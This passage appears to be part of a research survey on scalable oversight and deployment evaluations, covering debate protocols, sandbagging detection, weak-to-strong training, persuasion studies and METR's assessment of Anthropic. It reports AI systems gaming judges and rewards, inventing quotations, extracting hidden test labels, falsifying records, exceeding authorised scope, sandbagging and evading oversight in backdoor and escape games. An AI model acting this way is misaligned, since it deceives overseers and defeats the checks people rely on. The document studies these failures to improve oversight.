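Alice therefore gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, because she can't find the flaw either. She would gain if she could find it and Bob couldn't, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with somewhat more computing power than Alice, can choose probabilities that she can't reliably improve on. Alice also gets a reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her overall answer, so she loses that reward too if she lies.

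The last row of the table shows the scheme's weakness. Bob could insist that Alice's true conclusion is certainly false by saying that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he doesn't know which. Each of his ten probabilities is then off by only 0.1, so Alice gains little from correcting him, even though his conclusion is completely wrong. If she had split her argument into 1,000 claims, she would gain only 0.001.

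The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. When all ten parts have to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

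Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Overturning two of the eight would leave six, which is not a majority. If the two are picked uniformly at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being overturned, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all twelve studies to be right would have a ρ of 12.

The difference matters for training because the number of debates needed for a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Three rounds require about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,728 when ρ is 12. A ρ of 12 is no better than having Bob challenge one of twelve claims at random in each round.

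Alice must also know whether each smaller claim is true and find at least one stable way to split the argument. If she can't, the protocol may reject a true conclusion. It shouldn't accept a false one, because an honest Bob can counter a false argument whether or not it is stable. Mathematical proofs are likely to be wrongly rejected, since one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

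The proof also has practical limits. Its bound on Bob's computing work includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. For twelve claims, this factor is about 69 billion. Bob may need much less computing in practice, but the theorem guarantees him a fair contest only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it supports using debate to produce rewards more than it supports trusting the verdict on one important question.

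An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the mistake, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on systems far beyond human level

In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote all three debate papers and is now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript*, by LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records that the two took turns stating beliefs, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky has warned for many years that AI far beyond human ability would be extremely dangerous. He began by saying that he expects superalignment, the problem of making such AI do what people intend, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close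 neighbors". Irving indicated strong disagreement.

Some of the argument for Irving's position comes from his papers. A person who can't play Go well can still see who won, and the theorems extend this idea to judges who understand very little of what they are judging. Later papers have also weakened two assumptions that seemed to make the original proposal unworkable. The honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments don't necessarily win.

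Even if the theorems are correct, they may not apply in practice. They show which strategy earns the most, but training may stop at a worse one. Very capable models might cooperate against the judge, even though the rules make them opponents. If most people share a mistaken belief, a debater can win by steering the argument towards it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems, along with debaters who hide information in the smaller claims.

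Yudkowsky's statement is also about institutions, so even a flawless protocol wouldn't refute it. Companies would still have to use the protocol properly, probably under competitive pressure, and notice if training had gone wrong. The mistake in the stability theorem can support either side, because researchers found and fixed it, but only after it had appeared in a public version of a proof meant to make AI safer.

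Irving disagrees with Yudkowsky, but he doesn't think today's plans are good enough. In an interview with Tom Reed, he described the strategies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as some character training, some version of scalable oversight and "a lot of monitoring". He considers such plans plausible but sees little evidence that they will work for superintelligent systems.

### Training a model to investigate another model

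Monitoring raises questions that a debate about one answer may not settle, such as whether an agent underperforms when it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a plan to train a model to answer such questions about one other model, called the subject. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes the intended design.

The assistant would turn a question into a program that experiments on the subject and measures the result. In Steinhardt's example for sandbagging, the program has a model write 20 coding tasks of a certain kind. The subject attempts each task twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. A third model rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10. The program reports possible sandbagging if replies to the unlabelled tasks average more than 1.5 points higher. To find out where the subject sandbags,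 the assistant would look for kinds of task that produce such a gap.

Transluce plans to train the assistant in three stages:

1. It learns to predict the results of a large and varied set of experiments on the subject, many of them based on published research papers.
2. It practises harder investigations by reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can verify.
3. It learns to answer questions in ordinary language.

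A person could then run the assistant's program and examine the data without having to trust the assistant's explanation. The plan rests on a working hypothesis that any well-defined question about a model's behaviour can be expressed in this way. Transluce intends to scale up in stages and check at each stage whether the approach is on track.

Steinhardt writes that the training data can never be "wrong", because running each program gives its true output. This is true of the output, but the program may not measure what the question asks. As with other comparisons of this kind, a subject that recognised the unlabelled tasks as tests would show no gap. The model that rates the replies may also be too weak to detect a subtle drop in quality.

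A search through many kinds of task will also turn up some large gaps by chance. Rerunning each suspicious case on new tasks would eliminate most of these chance gaps, and a person could do that without being able to solve the coding tasks.

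## What happened when weaker judges graded stronger systems?

A judge who can't tell whether an agent's work is good also can't tell whether debate or critique has helped. Researchers therefore test oversight methods on questions that someone else can already answer, and hide the answers from the judge.

### Testing oversight while someone still knows the answer

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed the design now called sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than the judge but worse than an expert. The judge tries to get good work out of the model using the oversight method being tested, and the expert then checks the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple method, letting people chat with an unreliable AI assistant. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better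 than they had done without it.

Sandwiching needs an expert, so it can't test an agent that is better than everyone. It can show how well a method works when the agent is better than its judge by a certain amount, and researchers have to extrapolate to larger gaps.

Experimenters can also plant flaws in finished work and count how many a reviewer finds. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI team compared AI critics with the kind of contractors it used for ChatGPT. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on a task but sometimes lacked the knowledge it required, so the comparison is weak evidence about the best programmers. A count of planted bugs also doesn't measure how often critics report bugs that don't exist.

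Planting flaws can help estimate how many real ones a reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 of 20 planted bugs and six real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer found about 75% of them, so the code had about eight real bugs and two remain. But if the reviewer finds only 30% of real bugs, the code had 20 real bugs and 14 remain.

For methods that train a model on a weaker supervisor's labels, researchers use the performance gap recovered (PGR):

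PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. The measure becomes unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, a one-point error in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.5.

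### Judges who could not read the story

The easiest way to create a gap between judge and expert is to withhold information from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. In a debate, two people who had read the story each defended one of two answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser defended one answer, which was wrong half the time.

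Judges gave the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. More than half of the errors in consultancy came from advisers withholding relevant evidence. The team therefore expected skilled debaters to make debate more accurate and skilled advisers to make consultancy less accurate. When GPT-4 played the debaters and advisers, the two methods showed no difference, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

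*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) supported the prediction about skill. It used AI debaters and again hid the source text from the judges. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Both parts of this design favour debate. An adviser who is wrong half the time is a worst case. If an adviser were right nine times in ten, a judge who always believed the adviser would score 90%, better than the 84% from debate. Hiding the text also lets debaters help easily, by quoting passages the judge hasn't seen. A grader of an agent's work often has all the files but doesn't understand them.

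### When the judge can see everything

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on a wider range of problems, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models standing in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

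*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps to explain these mixed results. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with it. The comparison was fairer than before because the adviser defended its own answer and was not forced to lie. On three of five pairs of models, debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, though one of those gains fell to seven points with a simpler prompt. Debate had no measurable effect on the other two pairs.

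Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. On the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less checking once they had a critique. They summarised the criticism and treated it as evidence. Where debate worked, it cut the false pass rate by 7 to 10 points, and judges rejected good work about as often as before. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but anyone can test a critic and a judge for these two conditions before relying on them.

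Human judges may react differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a more specific claim, in turns of at most 100 words. The table gives the judges' accuracy before and after reading a debate. The AI judges in the table had no belief planted in their instructions.

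| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was the loss for Gemma. People who heard a single adviser did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

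The human judges' accuracy rose by 16 points, but only to 57.6%, which may be no better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, which would give a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%. The debates evidently corrected false beliefs, but they didn't make these people reliable. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

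The contrast between people and AI models in the paper's title also depends on their starting points. Most of the AI judges could already answer most of the questions, which left little room to improve, so Carro and colleagues also ran tests in which the instructions told the models to hold false beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved significantly after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. A model that keeps a belief it was told to hold may be following instructions, unlike a person who fails to see a good argument.

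*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study with human judges, is more encouraging about debate's effect on confidence. It compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies about COVID-19. Both people with mainstream views and sceptics reached more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who started wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy raised confidence by 20.0%, about twice as much as debate did. Overconfidence matters for grading because a judge who is unsure can ask for help.

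The weakest judges may do better if the two models don't compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the models worked through their disagreement step by step, and the judge then checked the outcome. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% but lowered that of two stronger judges by about 3%. The comparison across judges used only one pair of models. The approach also loses the protection of an opponent, since two models can agree on a wrong answer.

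### Training a model against a judge it can fool

The experiments above used models that had not been trained against their judges. Once a judge's verdict becomes a reward, the model learns whatever wins approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), researchers trained models on a reward that imitated human approval. Approval rose without any improvement in the work, and people made more mistakes when they evaluated the models' answers and programs. As a control, the researchers trained models on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On reading questions, this reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

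In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge saw only the written solution. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks made to look as if the judge had written them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

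In the debate version, one model learned to play both solver and critic, and the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's accuracy stayed roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. This stability is probably the more useful result, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

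The peak was also a little higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and that result. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7% here. On that definition, PGR was 0.56 without a critic and 0.76 with one. Two PGR figures are comparable only if they start from the same kind of baseline.

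The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, until the team limited it to 50 to 150 words. Although instructed to confirm correct solutions, it stopped doing so because the reward favoured objections. With a judge that could barely reason, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach the players to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them.

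### How quickly oversight fails as the gap widens

A method that works with a small gap may fail with a large one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having many pairs of models play games in which one side evades oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the evader's rating is *H* and the overseer's is *G*, the overseer wins with probability

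P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower in a game wins one time in eleven. The important question is how a gap in general ability translates into a gap in a particular game. The team took general ability from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, and estimated these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | The overseer's job | Success rate |
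|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but much of its lead comes from its rules, because a judge who picks between two debaters at random is right half the time. More encouragingly, in most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In the code game, stronger attackers won more often because more of their backdoors worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot, so part of the trend reflects better programming rather than better concealment.

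These rates already account for overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Splitting the gap makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the game's rules favour overseers by 400 points and the gap in general capability is also 400. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed only 52% of the time. Adding stages helps up to a point, and only if the rules favour overseers.

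The models are old now, and the backdoors were short enough to be obvious to many people. The differences between games matter more than the numbers themselves. They suggest that a success rate measured in debate does little to predict an overseer's chances of finding hidden code.

### Training a strong model on weak labels

Researchers can also train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hope that it outperforms the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced this experiment, using small models to label examples for large ones. It can work because the strong model may already have the relevant knowledge. If the supervisor's errors are random, the strong model learns the pattern behind the correct labels and ignores much of the noise, but it can also learn a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer answer. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*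 (2026) warns that strong models can become confidently wrong on exactly the examples their supervisors can't judge. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is averaged over all examples, so it can be high even when the strong model fails on these.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) that AI agents had found much better training methods than its researchers had. The experiment used two small open models from the Qwen family, one as supervisor and one as student. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a shared forum, reached 0.97 in five days and about 800 hours of combined work. This cost roughly $18,000.

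Two people could work at most 336 hours in seven days, even without sleep. These two were also adapting earlier methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows what a large amount of cheap agent time can achieve, but not that agents do better research per hour than people. The agents also submitted predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on the test data.

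Performance on new data is therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system produced a half-point improvement, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used in that trial as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report its PGR was 0.78. Nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at that scale.

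The agents also gamed the measure in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor after noticing that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted the hidden labels by changing one prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up or down. Anthropic found and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues tried to close the gaps, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low.

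The agents could tell a good method from a bad one because a program with the correct labels calculated the PGR. In the situation that weak-to-strong training is meant for, nobody has those labels, so nobody could calculate the scores that distinguish a method at 0.23 from one at 0.97. A method found this way is useful only if it keeps working on tasks where nobody can measure it, and the results on code and in production are reasons for caution. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a later study of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, has the same limit and acknowledges that results on benchmarks may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

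### Can a human judge resist a better persuader?

Any judge in a debate or a review is a target of persuasion, and AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. In one experiment, AI models competed with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, to change people's views on British policy. The debaters chose the issues, had time to research them, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching against the AI remained 4.1 points behind.

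The advantage disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages as short as the debaters' and send them as slowly. Without that limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's suspicion that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much was false.

This is strong evidence against letting an agent present its own work to a judge who hears from no one else. The agent could win approval just by making many claims, and the judge probably wouldn't notice which were untrue. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following months, but that doesn't help a grader who has to decide the same day.

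It is much weaker evidence against debate. The people in these conversations heard only one side, had no reward for reaching the right conclusion, and were discussing policies with no verifiable right answer. In a debate, an equally persuasive model argues the other side, so persuasiveness should partly cancel out. The outcome should then depend on whether a true position is easier to defend than a false one. The hidden-story experiments suggest that the true position is easier to defend, at least when judges can see genuine quotations. The 57.6% that people reached in Carro's debates, where they had only the debaters' claims to rely on, suggests that the advantage may be small.

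The AI lost its lead over the debaters when messages were short, and a word limit stopped the critic from overwhelming the judge in the mathematics experiment. Limits on length therefore look like an easy precaution, but a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle fault to somebody who doesn't know the field.

### From short questions to a week's work

A typical story in the New York experiment was about 6,300 tokens long, and a session took about 1,000 words. Some of the trajectories that METR investigated after the attack on Hugging Face ran to millions of tokens. Length alone may not prevent a judge from grading well, because debaters can quote the few lines that matter, as they did with the stories. But the quotations from the stories were certainly genuine. METR found that agents had falsified some of their own records, so a debate about a long run needs a log that the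 agent can't alter.

A bigger difference is that most of these judges chose between two answers, knowing that one was right, and could expect to score 50% by guessing. Somebody grading new software doesn't know how many serious faults it has, if any, and isn't given a second version that is known to be correct. In the mathematics experiment, the judge also had to assess only the final answer, so an unsound solution that ended with the right number counted as a success.

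Researchers could test oversight on work much closer to what agents now do. A good start would be to have people who can't program examine a translated program with the help of AI critics and estimate how many hidden tests it passes. The test results would then show how accurate the estimates were. The version of tokei that failed 96% of its tests because of one wrong character would be a hard case for them.

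## What can these evaluations support in a decision to deploy?

A high test score shows that an agent has an ability, and a low score is supposed to show that it lacks one. Decisions about whether an agent is safe to release have traditionally relied on low scores. A company that wants to release a model without special protections has to argue that the model can't, for example, break into a well-defended network, and its evidence is usually that the model tried and failed.

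### What a low score rules out

An agent that breaks into a realistic test network without cheating is capable of doing so, even if it succeeds only once in ten attempts. A failure may only reflect poor elicitation or sandbagging, so how strongly it suggests that the agent lacks the capability depends on how likely a capable agent would have been to pass.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. The model fails the test, which a model without the ability would always fail:

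| Chance that a capable model would have passed | Remaining chance that the model is capable |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

An agent's failure on a task is nearly conclusive evidence that it can't do the task when elicitation was good and the agent was trying. A poor harness or sandbagging can produce the same score, and in that case the developer learns almost nothing from it.

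The tasks also have to be about as hard as a real attack. If they are much harder, an agent can fail them all and still be dangerous. If they are much easier, every strong agent passes and the tasks are saturated. Saturation, which METR's time-horizon suite reached this year, doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it removes the evidence that the model is safe. LessWrong forum user wunan quotes a complaint that all the tests of AI research ability in an Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, were close to saturation and so provided very little evidence against an imminent acceleration of AI research.

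A developer with a saturated test suite can build harder tests, but these take time and may saturate too. It can also look for other kinds of evidence, or assume that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards will prevent harm.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to extra protection. Under the April 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-protected real systems without human help. An internal safety group reviews the test results and safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules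 after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold before it has proof. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and that the company had paused the internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). This approach makes poor elicitation less dangerous, because a weak test that can't rule out the ability leads to more protection.

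Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Crossing the threshold didn't prevent the release, but OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do serious damage. It had to argue instead that the safeguards would prevent that damage, and tests of hacking ability don't measure whether the model will refuse a determined attacker.

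GPT-6.1 Astra failed for another reason. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was evidence about the model's behaviour rather than its capability. It was also the easier kind to act on, because a model that oversteps its authority in a test has shown that it will sometimes do so.

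A clean result would have been harder to interpret, and any developer that fixes such a fault has the same problem before releasing the next version. If the developer trains the new model until it passes the old test, passing is weak evidence that the fault is gone. The developer needs new tests that weren't used in the repair.

### Anthropic's written arguments

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and made published Risk Reports a central part of it. In these reports, the company uses test results and other evidence to argue that the risk from its models is acceptable. According to Semafor, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacks adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The policy therefore commits the company more firmly to explaining risks than to pausing development because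 of them. Still, The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model over security concerns.

A developer can reach the right conclusion from poor evidence. In its February report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and imprecise questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, which Anthropic did not have when it decided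 to release the model.

For example, no benchmark can directly measure the policy's threshold for AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that researches careers and global risks, the threshold is the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold.

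### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined that claim from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Instead of giving the models a test, it studied the company. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it used:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- records of training compute, staff numbers and the efficiency of training methods;
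- the amount spent on running AI agents, and the amount of code written;
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that Claude had done by itself;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on an agreed range of subjects.

Anthropic refused a small number of requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to its systems or its unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that a wider range is plausible, from 1.3 to 3 times.

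METR's result depends on which models it includes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it adds new, unreleased Anthropic models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so research that needs judgement may not have sped up as much.

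METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, its rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

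Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a programmer who finishes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment.

METR's findings put Anthropic very close to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed that threshold. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to 80,000 Hours, METR got 1.97 from the company's private data. The public statement was true, but it didn't show how close the figure was to 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating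 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the report "overall understates" the acceleration.

A measurement with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. A company can therefore prepare its protections well before the best estimate reaches the threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. When 80,000 Hours reported this, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications.

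### Claude's share of the research

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. It put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so the index depends on an AI grader judging the work of a closely related model.

The low February figure gives some reassurance, because if the same grader rated both months, it can't have wrongly credited Claude with much of the human-led work in February. Grading errors could explain the rise only if the grader became more generous or human-led work became harder to recognise. Anthropic's researchers could test this by rating a sample of the August projects themselves.

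The index and METR's estimate measure different things. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74), well short of 1.9. The two figures are compatible because Claude mostly helps with work that people still lead. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw signs that Claude's independent contributions would soon matter more.

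### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes how much of the speedup is due to AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Computing power for experiments is separate from computing power for the main training runs, which METR ruled out as a cause of the speedup.

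Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes both human and AI work. If labour and compute both double, progress also doubles. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by 1.46, and doubling compute alone would multiply it by 1.37, so labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would leave about 44% for AI, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the true share is below half.

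Whether the extra computing power should count as AI's contribution depends on the question. If Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, and METR's higher share is reasonable. But a regulator who wants to slow the process needs to know that chips account for half of it. Tadepalli argues that his result supports limits on R&D compute. The result also suggests that AI can't keep accelerating research at the same rate if the supply of chips stops growing.

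Other critics question the acceleration itself. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which would normally produce a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump reduces the acceleration to about 1.4. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic is repeating what happened at OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it began training models to reason at length, before agents were good enough to help much with research. If Anthropic made the same change a year later, its scores would speed up in the same way even if Claude had not helped with the research.

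METR accepts that Anthropic may partly have been catching up, which would fit the lower figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and aren't the main reason for its conclusion.

Outsiders cannot check that reply. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. That is a plausible safety reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.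 METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders who saw it might still disagree.

The public evidence supports some acceleration, probably to between 1.4 and 2 times the old rate. The claim that AI causes most of this acceleration depends much more on evidence that METR saw privately.

### When no single test is decisive

In a safety case, a developer claims that a system is safe enough for a particular use, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The method is useful when no test can settle the main claim, because readers can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and what would go wrong if the evidence were mistaken.

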